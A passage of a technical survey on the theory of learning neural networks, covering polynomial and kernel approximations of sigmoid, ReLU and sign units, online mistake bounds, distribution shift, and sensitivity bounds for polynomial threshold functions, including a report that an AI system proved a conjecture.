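If the inputs and the weight vector w are scaled to length at most 1, the weighted sum t = w·x lies between −1 and 1. If the polynomial p(t) = β₀ + β₁t + … + β_d t^d stays within ε of the activation on that interval, then p(w·x) is within ε of the neuron's output, and it is a polynomial of degree at most d in the inputs. Expanding (w·x)ʲ gives every ordered product of j inputs, with the matching product of weights as its coefficient. The squares of these coefficients add up to |w|²ʲ, which is at most 1. So the coefficient vector of p(w·x) has squared length at most β₀² + … + β_d², however many inputs there are.

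A sigmoid needs only a very low degree. The straight line 0.5 + 0.236t is within 0.005 of it on this interval, a cubic is within 0.00012, and each further increase of two in the degree divides the error by about 41, so degree O(log(1/ε)) is enough. Longer weight vectors need a higher degree. If w has length W, the sum ranges from −W to W, and on that scale the sigmoid looks like a steep step. For large W the degree needed is about (W/π) ln(0.64/ε).

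A polynomial is smooth, so it can only approximate the corner of a ReLU at 0. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, we can approximate the ReLU by approximating |t|. Truncating the Chebyshev series of |t| at an even degree d gives an approximation to the ReLU with error 1/(π(d + 1)), so reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times the degree. Goel, Kanade and colleagues (2016), in *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time*, note that a degree of order 1/ε is essentially the lowest possible for error ε. Their polynomial has a coefficient norm of 2^O(1/ε).

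A sign unit jumps from −1 to 1, so every continuous function misses it by at least 1 somewhere near the jump. A polynomial can therefore approximate it closely only where |t| is at least some margin γ. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (Goel and Klivans, 2017) uses a polynomial of degree O((1/γ) log(1/τ)) that is within τ of the sign outside this band and has absolute value at most 1 + τ inside it. Bernstein's inequality shows that the factor 1/γ is unavoidable. It states that a polynomial of degree d with absolute value at most 1 on [−1, 1] has slope at most d/√(1 − t²) at t. The approximation has to climb from about −1 to about 1 across a band of width 2γ, so its slope must reach about 1/γ somewhere in the band, and its degree must be at least about 1/γ.

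| Activation | Degree for error 0.01 | Degree for error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, weight vector of length 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sigmoid, weight vector of length 100 | 133 | 205 |
| ReLU | 32 | 318 |
| Sign, outside a band of γ = 0.1 | 105 | 207 |
| Sign, outside a band of γ = 0.01 | 1057 | 2071 |

These degrees come from truncating Chebyshev series (for the sign function, the series of a steep sigmoid), so they are sufficient but not always the smallest possible.

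The degrees for the sign are much higher than those from Newman's ratios, which give the AND of two halfspaces with margin 0.0001 a PTF of degree 18. By Bernstein's inequality, a polynomial that approximates just one of those halfspaces to within ½ needs degree at least 3333. The PTF can have a lower degree because it only needs the right sign, but its degree grows with the number of units. Polynomial approximations of the units can be added together, so the width of a layer does not affect the degree. They also give each unit's approximate value, which the next layer needs.

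### Learning one unit

The learner does not need to know the approximating polynomial. It searches among all polynomials of degree d whose coefficient vector has length at most R, using the kernel

1 + x·z + (x·z)² + … + (x·z)^d.

For inputs of length at most 1, the algorithm needs on the order of dR²/ε² examples, regardless of the number of input coordinates. The search is a convex problem, which the kernel reduces to one unknown per example. Degree matters mainly because R can grow exponentially with it. For any polynomial of degree d with values between −1 and 1 on the interval, R is at most √(d + 1) · (4e)^d.

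An early theorem of this kind is about learning halfspaces when some labels are wrong. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, replaced the hard threshold with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−4Lt)), whose slope at 0 is L, and treated its output as the probability that the label is 1. Their kernel, 1/(1 − ½x·z), includes monomials of every degree but gives less weight to the higher ones.

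1. Let B bound the sum of 2ʲβⱼ². For B = 2L⁴ + exp(7L ln(2L/ε) + 3), some polynomial within this bound is within ε of the sigmoid.
2. Finding the polynomial with the smallest average absolute error on the sample is a convex problem.
3. With about B/ε² examples, the best polynomial on the sample is also close to the best on the distribution.

The resulting predictor has error at most ε above that of the best such sigmoid, for any distribution and any labels, and the running time is exponential in L log(L/ε). When L is about ln(2/ε)/(4μ), the predictor is also nearly as accurate as the best halfspace, if every input within μ of the halfspace's boundary counts as a mistake for the halfspace. An earlier method by Shai Ben-David and Hans Simon, which searches over subsets of the examples, has a running time with 1/μ² in the exponent instead of 1/μ, up to logarithmic factors.

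Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for B is far from tight. For L = 3 and ε = 0.1 it gives about 4 × 10³⁸, but truncating the sigmoid's Chebyshev series at degree 7 gives an error below 0.1 with B about 3700. They suggest choosing B by cross-validation, which can make the method much faster than its guarantee implies. The exponential growth in L is harder to avoid, because under a standard assumption about lattice problems no algorithm runs in time polynomial in L.

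For a single ReLU on inputs of length 1, Goel and colleagues obtained a running time of 2^O(1/ε) · n^O(1), again for any distribution and any labels. This is polynomial in n as long as ε is at least of order 1/log n. Their learner can also separately control how often it predicts a positive value when the label is 0 and its loss on the positive labels. They give the example of a newspaper that scores readers' comments and would rather reject a passable comment than publish a bad one.

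### Two and three layers

Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, because substituting a polynomial of degree a into one of degree b gives a polynomial of degree ab.

Suppose a network of sigmoids has inputs and first-layer weight vectors of length at most 1, and the absolute weights entering each later unit add up to at most 4. To approximate the output of a two-layer network to within 0.01, cubics are enough for the first layer. The output unit's sum lies between −4 and 4, where a polynomial of degree 5 approximates the sigmoid with error 0.0066. Composing these gives a polynomial of degree 3 × 5 = 15 that approximates the network.

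With a third layer, the middle layer's errors can reach the output at full size, because the weights can multiply them by 4 before the output sigmoid, whose slope is at most ¼, divides them by at least 4. With degree 5 in both later layers, the total error would be about 0.013. Raising the middle layer to degree 7 reduces it to 0.0083, and the network becomes a polynomial of degree 3 × 7 × 5 = 105. For 100 inputs, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ monomials of degree up to 15 and about 3 × 10⁶⁰ of degree up to 105, so only a kernel can handle them.

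ReLUs need higher degrees. Suppose the absolute weights entering each unit after the first layer add up to at most 1, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. With two hidden layers, each can have an error of 0.05, which takes degree 6 per layer and gives a composed polynomial of degree 36. With three, each can have a third of the error, which takes degree 10 per layer and gives degree 1000. This division of the error follows from a theorem of Goel and colleagues for activations of slope at most 1. If a network has D hidden layers and the absolute weights at each unit add up to at most W, approximating every activation to within ε/(D·Wᴰ) is enough for a total error of ε.

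Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, studied networks whose activation is already a polynomial, the square z². A network with t such layers computes a polynomial of degree at most 2ᵗ, so for fixed t one can learn it in polynomial time by listing the monomials. With three layers and 100 inputs, there are about 3.5 × 10¹¹ monomials. Squaring units can also multiply, since xy = ¼((x + y)² − (x − y)²), so about log T layers of them can build any polynomial of degree T in one variable. A network of squaring units can therefore closely approximate a sigmoid network while being deeper by only a logarithmic factor.

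This leads to a PTF. Suppose the label is the sign of f(x), where f is a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids, and |f(x)| is at least 1 on all the data. A polynomial g within ½ of f then has the same sign as f and size at least ½, so the label is a PTF with a margin. If every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most L, Livni and colleagues learn such networks in time polynomial in 1/ε and n^(4L ln(11L² + 1)). This is polynomial in n for any fixed L, but the exponent is already 55 for L = 3, so the algorithm is not usable in practice.

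They also gave a practical method for training networks with one hidden layer of squaring units, adding one unit at a time. The best weights for each new unit are an extreme eigenvector of a matrix computed from the data, so each step is fast. After on the order of k²/ε steps, the network's loss is within ε of that of the best network with k units, provided the output weights are at most 1 in size. On a pedestrian-detection task with 40 hidden units, the method gave slightly lower error than training the same network by gradient descent.

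Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, built the layers into the kernel. They start from K₀ = x·z and apply the rule Kₚ = 1/(2 − Kₚ₋₁) once for each hidden layer. They assume that the first-layer weight vectors have length at most L and that the absolute weights entering each later unit add up to at most L. The second condition makes the number of units irrelevant, because if every unit in a layer corresponds to a coefficient vector of length at most R, any weighted sum of them that meets the condition has length at most LR. The number of examples and the running time are then polynomial in 1/ε and in a quantity F(k, L) that depends on the number of hidden layers k, the bound L and the activation.

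F can be enormous. For squaring units it is a polynomial in L of degree 2^(k+1) − 1. For a smooth function close to the sigmoid, each layer turns a norm of λ into one of roughly e^(2πλ²). With L = 3, the bound on F is about 10²⁷ for one hidden layer and a number with about 3 × 10⁵⁴ digits for two. "Polynomial time" here means with k and L held constant. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that the kernel performed about as well as ordinary networks of the time on images of handwritten digits, so the data must have been much easier than the worst case.

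Their method requires an activation that equals a power series, which rules out the ReLU because of its corner. Goel and colleagues showed that a polynomial close to the activation is enough, which extended the method to ReLU networks. For one hidden layer of k ReLUs with bounded weights, the running time is 2^O(√k/ε) · n^O(1). Since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), a small tree of ReLUs can compute the largest of k linear functions, so their result also gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for fitting these maxima to data for fixed k and ε.

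### Keeping the output activation

The output unit does not need a polynomial if the learner can work with its activation directly. Alphatron, the algorithm of Goel and Klivans, learns functions of the form u(f(x)), where u is a known increasing function with slope at most L and a kernel polynomial can approximate f. It predicts

h(x) = u(α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_mK(x, x_m)),

starting with every αᵢ at 0, and then repeatedly adds a small multiple of yᵢ − h(xᵢ) to each αᵢ. The labels may be noisy, but their average at each x must equal the network's output there.

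The squared error is not convex in these coefficients, but the algorithm still makes progress. Let v be the coefficient vector of the polynomial for f, and let a and b be the values that v and the current coefficients give at some input. Because u is increasing with slope at most L,

(u(a) − u(b))(a − b) ≥ (u(a) − u(b))²/L.

Each update therefore moves the current vector closer to v by an amount proportional to the current squared error, apart from small terms for noise and approximation. The initial distance to v is at most the length of v, so the error cannot stay large for many steps.

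In the two-layer sigmoid example, keeping the output activation lowers the degree from 15 to 3. Goel and Klivans used this approach to learn a layer of k sigmoids followed by u in time polynomial in n, k, L and 1/ε. For a hidden layer of ReLUs, the number of examples rises to 2^O(kL/ε).

The sigmoid theorem requires first-layer weight vectors of length 1, which is restrictive. On inputs of length 1, each such sigmoid is within 0.005 of a straight line. The vector of output weights also has length 1, so with k hidden units their absolute values add up to at most √k. For 100 hidden units, the weighted sum of the hidden units is therefore within 0.05 of a linear function, and to that accuracy the network is a single unit. The theorem still covers networks that differ from a single unit in finer detail, but it would cover strongly nonlinear ones only if the weight vectors could be longer. Goel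 and Klivans point out that with weight vectors of polynomial length, the problem becomes as hard as learning intersections of halfspaces.

If the first layer uses sign units, the guarantee requires a margin instead. Learning u applied to a weighted sum of halfspaces with margin ρ takes (LA/ε)^O(1/ρ) examples, where A is the sum of the absolute weights. As a special case, an intersection of t halfspaces can be learned in time polynomial in n and (t/ε)^(C/ρ) for a constant C. For a constant margin this is polynomial in t, whereas Klivans and Servedio's earlier bound was quasipolynomial. For intersections alone, the kernel perceptron with a Chebyshev polynomial improves the 1/ρ in the exponent to 1/√ρ.

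| Result | Network | Labels | Time, apart from factors polynomial in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | one sigmoid of slope L | arbitrary | exponential in L log(L/ε) |
| Livni and colleagues | one hidden layer of sigmoids, weight sums at most L | sign of the output, size at least 1 | n^O(L log L), polynomial in 1/ε |
| Zhang and colleagues | k hidden layers, smooth activation, weight sums at most L | arbitrary | polynomial in 1/ε and F(k, L) |
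| Goel and colleagues | one hidden layer of k ReLUs | arbitrary | 2^O(√k/ε) |
| Goel and Klivans | k sigmoids, then a known u of slope L | average equals the output | polynomial in k, L and 1/ε |
| Goel and Klivans | k ReLUs, then a known u of slope L | average equals the output | 2^O(kL/ε) |

All of these results are for improper learning, usually with a kernel predictor, which needs up to one kernel evaluation per training example to make each prediction. The learner never finds the network's weights, although Goel and Klivans can compute the coefficient of any chosen monomial. The theorems show that bounded networks are learnable, but not what gradient descent finds when it is used to train the network itself.

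### Sign networks with a margin

The polynomial approach can handle a sign unit with margin γ, but its complexity is exponential in 1/γ. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) studied how many mistakes a learner must make even with unlimited computing time. As in the perceptron's mistake bound, the examples arrive one at a time and in any order. The inputs lie in the unit ball, and a sign network labels them. Some margin is necessary even for a single threshold on a line, because an adversary can otherwise force unlimited mistakes by always placing the next input between the closest positive and negative examples.

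They first assume a margin only in the first hidden layer, where every input lies at least γ₁ from every unit's boundary. The first layer cuts the ball into regions, and the later layers only assign labels to them. If two inputs lie in different regions, some first-layer boundary separates them and stays at least γ₁ away from every input in the sequence. Let TS(d, γ₁) be the largest number of points in d dimensions that hyperplanes can separate from one another in this way. The inputs then occupy at most TS(d, γ₁) regions, and the learner makes at most TS(d, γ₁)/γ₁² mistakes, up to logarithmic factors. For some networks the number of mistakes must be at least TS(d, γ₁), because the later layers can give each region any label.

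This number grows exponentially with the dimension when the margin is small. It is at least about (1/(γ₁√d))ᵈ, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 inputs and a margin of 0.01. A margin in the first layer is therefore enough for learning in principle but does not make it cheap. Daniely and colleagues give two further conditions that remove the dependence on d:

- If the label depends only on k unknown directions in the input space, k replaces d, and TS(k, γ₁) is at most (1.5/γ₁)ᵏ.
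- If every unit in every layer has margin at least γ, the number of mistakes is about log Y / γ^(4L+2), up to logarithmic factors, where Y is the number of labels and L the number of hidden layers.

The second bound comes from keeping only a random sample of the network's hidden units. Suppose the network has one hidden layer and its output unit has margin γ. A majority vote over the sampled units replaces the output unit, with each hidden unit sampled with probability proportional to its output weight. Because every hidden unit has margin γ on every input, the perceptron's mistake bound limits the VC dimension of the relevant class to 1/γ². A single sample of about 1/γ⁴ units is therefore enough to reproduce the output on all inputs, and learning each unit takes about 1/γ² mistakes. The product, 1/γ⁶, is the bound for L = 1. Each further hidden layer adds another factor of 1/γ⁴, and it is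 not known whether this exponential growth with depth is necessary.

At a margin of 0.1, this bound is about a million mistakes for one hidden layer and 10¹⁰ for two. For a fixed depth it is polynomial in 1/γ, whereas the kernel results are exponential. The learner takes a weighted vote over a class of experts, one for each way the first layer might divide the inputs. The mistake bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of experts, but running them all takes time proportional to their number.

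The margin condition is also stricter in wide layers, because Daniely and colleagues scale each layer's outputs to a vector of length 1. An output unit that computes the AND of 10 hidden units then has a margin of about 1/10, and one that computes the majority of 101 hidden units can have a margin as small as 1/101.

They argue that results of this kind extend beyond sign networks. If a unit's weighted sum r always has |r| ≥ γ, any activation that agrees with the sign for |r| ≥ γ gives the same output on every input, whatever it does in between. For example,

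max(0, r/γ + 1) − max(0, r/γ − 1) − 1

equals −1 for r ≤ −γ and 1 for r ≥ γ, and rises in a straight line between them. A sign network with a margin at every unit therefore has an exact copy on the same data with twice as many ReLUs. An ordinary sigmoid, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, never quite reaches either value, but if it is steep enough, the margin of the next layer absorbs the difference.

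The argument applies only to networks whose units all saturate on all the data. In a typical ReLU network, the next layer uses the size of a unit's output, so no sign unit with the same weights can replace it. The smooth activation has slope 1/γ, so a small margin in the sign network becomes a large weight norm in the smooth one. The bounds in the kernel theorems grow exponentially with that norm, so they are still large when the margin is small.

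### Inputs from a different distribution

All the guarantees above, apart from the online ones, assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled ones from a test distribution, which can be almost arbitrary. It may decline to output a predictor, but if it outputs one, then with high probability the predictor's error on the test distribution is at most ε above the sum of two benchmarks: the smallest training error of any network in the class, and the smallest combined training and test error of any single network in the class.

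The kernel makes this possible with a moderate number of examples. The learner draws m inputs from each distribution, uses the kernel values at these 2m points as its features, and fits a combination of the features to the training labels. Some other combination, which the learner cannot identify, does well on both distributions. The two combinations agree closely on the training distribution because both fit it, so the fitted one can do badly on the test distribution only if they differ there. To check for this, the learner uses fresh inputs to compute the largest factor by which the mean square of any combination of the features can grow from training to test, which is an eigenvalue problem. If the factor is more than slightly above 1, the learner refuses.

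For training inputs in the unit ball, the running times match the best known for learning without distribution shift. They are polynomial for one hidden layer of sigmoids and 2^O(1/ε) times a polynomial for a single ReLU. The training distribution must also satisfy an extra condition, that polynomials do not take rare but extremely large values under it. Without this condition, the test might fail even when the training and test distributions are the same. The learner is required to accept only when they are the same, so it may also refuse when the shift is harmless.

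Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found a way to stop the factors of 1/ε from multiplying with depth. They approximate the whole network as a single function of its k first-layer sums, rather than replacing the activations one by one. If that function has bounded slope, a theorem of approximation theory gives a polynomial whose degree is of order k√k/ε at any fixed depth. For the three-layer ReLU example with k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 316, ignoring the theorem's constant factor, compared with 1000 from the layer-by-layer method. With 100 first-layer units it is 10,000, so the gain is limited to narrow networks. The running time for such networks, 2 to the power of k√k/ε up to logarithmic factors, is still exponential in 1/ε.

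When the training inputs have no fixed bound, as with normally distributed inputs, the kernel no longer reduces the running time. The learner instead compares the moments of the two distributions directly, which takes time n^poly(1/ε) for a single ReLU with bounded labels.

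## Sensitivity arguments: learning under known distributions and lower bounds on network size

Kernel methods are much less efficient when the margin is small, because their polynomials must approximate each unit on every input. A learner that knows the distribution of the inputs needs only a polynomial that is close on average, even if its errors are large on the few inputs near a boundary. The degree of that polynomial depends on how often the function's value changes when its input changes slightly.

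### Average sensitivity, noise sensitivity and surface area

The sensitivity of a Boolean function f at an input x is the number of bits of x that would change f(x) if flipped alone. The average sensitivity AS(f) is the mean of this number over uniformly random x. The noise sensitivity NS_δ(f) is the probability that f(x) ≠ f(y), where x is uniformly random and y is a copy of x with each bit flipped independently with probability δ.

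On 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 1 for a function that copies one bit, 8.0 for majority and 101 for parity. Majority is sensitive only on the 16% of inputs that split 51 to 50, and there only at the 51 bits on the winning side. If each bit is flipped independently with probability δ = 0.01, the output changes with probability 1% for the one-bit function, 5.4% for majority and 43.5% for parity.

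For normally distributed real inputs, the corresponding quantity is the Gaussian surface area Γ of the region where f = 1. It is the probability that a random point lies outside the region but within distance r of it, divided by r, in the limit as r goes to 0. A halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin has Γ = 1/√(2π), about 0.4, which is the standard normal density at 0.

On bits, we can read both sensitivities off the Fourier expansion of f. Let W_j be the sum of the squared coefficients on monomials of degree j. These weights add up to 1. Flipping bit i reverses exactly those monomials that contain xᵢ, and this leads to

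AS(f) = Σ j·W_j and NS_δ(f) = ½ Σ (1 − (1 − 2δ)ʲ)·W_j.

A function's average sensitivity is the average degree of the terms in its Fourier expansion, weighted by their squared coefficients, and a function that rarely changes under noise has little weight at high degrees.

### Polynomial regression

To get a polynomial close to f, first smooth f. Let g(x) be the average of f(y) over noisy copies y of x. Since f takes only the values 1 and −1, the average of |f − g| is exactly 2NS_δ(f). Smoothing multiplies each coefficient of degree j by (1 − 2δ)ʲ, so dropping all terms of g above degree k changes it by at most (1 − 2δ)ᵏ in root mean square. The remaining polynomial p therefore satisfies

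average of |f − p| ≤ 2NS_δ(f) + (1 − 2δ)ᵏ.

Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio showed in 2008 how to use such approximations to learn when the labels are arbitrary. Their algorithm, L₁ polynomial regression, has three steps.

1. Draw labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and list the values of all monomials of degree at most k.
2. Find the polynomial p of degree at most k with the smallest average |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|. This is a linear program.
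3. Choose the cut-off t between −1 and 1 for which sign(p(x) − t) makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, and output that function.

A cut-off drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] gives the wrong label at x with probability at most |p(x) − y|/2. The best cut-off is at least as good as a random one, so its training error is at most half the average of |p − y|. Let f be the best function in the class, with error opt, and let q be a polynomial with average |f − q| at most ε. The average of |q − y| is at most ε + 2·opt, and the average of |p − y| is no larger, where p is the polynomial from step 2. The training error is therefore at most opt + ε/2, and with n^O(k) examples the error on new inputs is nearly the same.

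Regression takes time n^O(k), where k depends on ε. Unlike the distribution-free method, which takes time n^O(d), it allows any labels, as long as the inputs follow the assumed distribution.

### The Gotsman–Linial conjecture

In 1994 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial asked how large the average sensitivity of a degree-d PTF can be. They conjectured that a symmetric function, one that depends only on how many bits are on, attains the maximum by changing sign d times between the layers of the cube closest to the middle. For fixed d and large n, this function's average sensitivity is about 0.8d√n.

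For halfspaces this is easy to prove. Flipping a bit to match the sign of its weight can only raise the weighted sum. The probability that flipping bit i changes f(x) is therefore the average of f(x)sᵢxᵢ, where sᵢ is the sign of the weight, and AS(f) is the average of f(x)(s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ). For any function with values 1 and −1, this is at most the average absolute value of a sum of n random signs, which is about √(2n/π) or 0.8√n. Majority attains this bound. From degree 2 on, flipping a bit can raise or lower the polynomial depending on the other bits, so the argument fails.

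*Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* gave one of the first nontrivial bounds on average sensitivity for higher degrees. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) quotes the bound as 2^O(d) · log n · n^(1−1/(4d+2)). The proof has two cases. If no variable has much influence on the polynomial, its values have nearly the same distribution for random bits as for normally distributed inputs, where the problem is easier. Otherwise, fixing a few influential variables usually either settles the sign or leaves a polynomial of the first kind. For fixed d, the bound led to the first polynomial-time agnostic learner of degree-d PTFs under uniformly random bits. It is numerically very weak, since at degree 2, even with the 2^O(d) factor set to 1, it improves on the trivial bound AS(f) ≤ n only for n above 3 × 10¹⁵.

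The correct power of n came from Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, with the bound

AS(f) ≤ √n · (log n)^O(d log d) · 2^O(d² log d).

Kane split the variables at random into b blocks. AS(f) is the sum over the blocks of the expected average sensitivity of f when all variables outside the block are fixed at random. The proof tracks how much p typically changes relative to its own size. Restricting p to one block divides this ratio by about √b, so summing over the b blocks multiplies the bound by about √b instead of b. Repeating the split down to single variables gives √n, with logarithmic factors from the small loss in each round.

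In 2018, Brynmor Chapman disproved the exact form of the conjecture for almost all n and d by showing that some other PTFs are slightly more sensitive than the symmetric ones. This left open whether AS(f) is at most a constant times d√n, which would be enough for the learning results. In January 2026, *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* still stated this bound as a conjecture and proposed a weaker conjecture for the function that is 1 where p ≠ 0 and 0 where p = 0.

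An AI system, GPT-6 Pro, proved the weaker conjecture autonomously. Grebennikov checked the argument and rewrote it in a few pages in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (2026). The proof concerns ratios f = p/q of polynomials of degree at most d with |f| ≤ 1 on the cube, and it uses little beyond linear algebra.

1. Multiplying functions on the cube by f is a linear map. In the basis of monomials, its matrix has in row S and column T the Fourier coefficient of f on the variables that lie in exactly one of S and T.
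2. For each k, take the block of this matrix whose rows are the monomials of degree above k and whose columns are those of degree at most k. The squares of a matrix's entries add up to at most its rank times the square of its norm, and the norm is at most 1 because |f| ≤ 1.
3. The rank of the block is small. If h has degree at most k − d, the map takes qh to ph, and both have degree at most k, so the block sends qh to zero. The rank is therefore at most the number of monomials of degree k − d + 1 to k.
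4. Add up over all k. Each of the 2ⁿ monomials counts at most d times on the rank side, for a total of at most d·2ⁿ. On the other side, the square of each coefficient of degree j occurs about 2ⁿ√(j/2π) times.

Dividing by 2ⁿ shows that Σ √j·W_j is at most about √(2π)·d. Since j ≤ √n·√j, the sum Σ j·W_j is at most about √(2πn)·d. The function that is 1 where p ≠ 0 is the limit of p/(p + ε) as ε goes to 0, so the bound applies to it. For fixed d, the result is within a factor of π/2 of the best possible.

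The sign of p has no such approximation at the same degree. Newman's rational functions approximate the sign, but if |p| ranges from 1 to N, they multiply the degree by about log N, and this factor would appear in the bound.

OpenAI's preprint of 25 September 2026 avoids this loss, with a related argument and several further ingredients. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it among the results of an unreleased internal model. Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026), in *Estimates for the Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, give its theorem: every PTF of degree d on n bits satisfies

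AS(f) ≤ 8d√n.

This proves the conjecture in its O(d√n) form. The constant is about ten times that of the symmetric example, so the true maximum for a given n and d is still unknown. The bound is smaller than the trivial bound of n once n exceeds 64d², which is 256 for quadratics.

### What the bound gives a learner

An argument of Yuval Peres turns average sensitivity into noise sensitivity. Sort the n bits at random into m groups, fix a random input x, and consider f as a function of m new signs that decide which groups to flip. This is a PTF of degree at most d on m bits, so its average sensitivity is at most 8d√m. Flipping one group chosen at random flips each original bit independently with probability 1/m, and it changes f with probability at most 8d√m/m. With δ = 1/m this is

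NS_δ(f) ≤ 8d√δ,

which does not involve n. Putting this into the smoothing bound and choosing δ = (ε/32d)² gives an average error of at most ε at degree

k = 512 d² ln(2/ε)/ε².

Agnostic learning of degree-d PTFs under uniformly random bits thus takes time n to the power d²/ε², up to constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent. Kane's theorem already gave an exponent with the factor 1/ε², but with additional powers of log(1/ε) that grew with d and a factor exponential in d² log d. The new theorem helps with polynomial regression, but not with learning under arbitrary distributions. A sharp bound already existed for normally distributed inputs.

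The constants are still very large. For a halfspace and ε = 0.1, k is about 153,000. Degree n is always enough for n-bit inputs, so at this accuracy the bound is an improvement only for inputs with more than roughly 153,000 bits.

### Normally distributed inputs

Kane settled the Gaussian version in 2011 with a short argument. Draw two independent normal vectors X and Y and follow the circle X cos θ + Y sin θ. Along it, p is a trigonometric polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most 2d zeros unless it vanishes everywhere. The sign therefore changes at most 2d times in a full turn. Every point of the circle has the same distribution as X, so a step of angle φ changes the sign with probability at most 2d · φ/2π = dφ/π. For small φ, the step moves the point by about φY. The chance of crossing the boundary is then Γφ√(2/π), because the part of Y perpendicular to the boundary has mean absolute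 value √(2/π). Comparing the two gives

Γ ≤ d/√(2π).

Chang and colleagues note that even the constant is sharp. A PTF whose boundary consists of d parallel surfaces near the origin can come arbitrarily close to the bound.

Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Servedio get a regression degree from this by truncating the Hermite expansion of f, the counterpart of the Fourier expansion for normal inputs. The weight above degree k is of order Γ/√k. This weight is the mean-square error, so reducing it to ε² ensures an average error of at most ε, which requires k of order Γ²/ε⁴. A proof from March 2026 lowers this degree to Γ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, by smoothing f before truncating.

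Kane's bound on sign changes lets us compare the two at ε = 0.1.

- Without smoothing, the weight above degree k is at most 1.41d/√k. It reaches ε² = 0.01 at k ≈ 19,900d², or about 80,000 for a quadratic.
- With smoothing by a step of angle φ, the average error is at most 2dφ/π + e^(−kφ²/2). Taking φ = πε/(4d) makes the first term ε/2, and the second is also ε/2 at k ≈ 970d², or about 3900 for a quadratic.

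At this accuracy, Γ²/ε⁴ is 100 times Γ²/ε², but the degrees differ only by a factor of about 20 once constants and the logarithm are included. Statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages, cannot do much better than the new degree. The method is still impractical, because learning a halfspace on 100 inputs takes degree 970, and a polynomial of that degree has about 10¹⁴³ monomials.

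The same bound applies to sign networks. If a network has k units in its first layer, its boundary lies within the k hyperplanes of those units, whatever the later layers do, so its surface area is at most k/√(2π). *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026), which studies sign networks of depth two, reviews both approaches to learning, using noise sensitivity for uniform bits and surface area for normal inputs. The table gives regression degrees for normal inputs.

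| Class | Surface area at most | Regression degree, up to log factors |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-d PTF | d/√(2π) | d²/ε² |
| AND of k halfspaces | order √(log k) | (log k)/ε² |
| Any function of k halfspaces | k/√(2π) | k²/ε² |
| Convex set that depends on k directions | order k^(1/4) | √k/ε² |

The AND of two halfspaces can need threshold degree proportional to n, but under normally distributed inputs, a polynomial threshold function whose degree does not depend on n can approximate it to within error ε. The hard inputs in Sherstov's construction lie close to the boundary, where normal inputs rarely fall, so the results in the table don't need a margin assumption.

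### Checking the distribution

A learner can measure its error on fresh examples, but if the error is large, it cannot determine whether the labels are noisy or the inputs are not normally distributed. In 2023 Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed testable learning to deal with this. A tester first examines the data and must accept, with high probability, when the inputs follow the assumed distribution. Whenever it accepts, the learner's error must be within ε of the lowest error in the class, even if the inputs follow some other distribution.

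The natural test compares the averages of all monomials up to some degree k with the values they should have. Regression then works as before if f has sandwiching polynomials, which are two polynomials of degree k with p₁ ≤ f ≤ p₂ everywhere and a small average gap p₂ − p₁. The gap is a polynomial, so its average stays small under every distribution that passes the test, and |f − p₁| is never larger than the gap. An ordinary approximating polynomial p is not enough, because |f − p| is not a polynomial and its average can change even when every tested average is right.

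Sandwiching takes a higher degree. According to *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026), the AND of k halfspaces has sandwiching polynomials of degree about k³/τ⁴ with gap τ. For two halfspaces and τ = 0.1, this degree is 80,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 100 for 1/τ². For PTFs of any constant degree, *Testably Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* showed that matching a number of moments polynomial in 1/ε is enough for testable learning under normal inputs, which therefore takes time n^poly(1/ε), as agnostic learning does.

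Regression is harder under some other distributions. For a single halfspace under logconcave distributions, a family that includes the normal, exponential and uniform distributions on convex sets, it takes time n^{exp(poly(1/ε))}. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) avoids this running time for functions that depend on only a few unknown directions, including constant-degree PTFs in those directions. It uses a form of boosting that trains each weak predictor on reweighted data. The reweighted inputs no longer follow a logconcave distribution, so the algorithm cuts the space into convex regions. In most of these regions the low-degree moments are still about right, and a low-degree polynomial correlates with the labels.

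For a constant number of directions, the number of examples is polynomial in n and 1/ε, and the time is polynomial in n and slightly more than polynomial in 1/ε. In exchange, the error is (1 + c)·opt + ε, for a constant c > 0 that the user chooses, instead of regression's opt + ε. If the best function errs on 5% of inputs and c = 0.1, the guarantee is 5.5% + ε. The method also gives testable learners when the logconcave distribution is known. For halfspaces, the best earlier polynomial-time guarantee in the testable model was of order √opt, even for normal inputs, which is about 10% when opt is 1%. The new guarantee is opt times logarithmic factors.

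### Corrupted data

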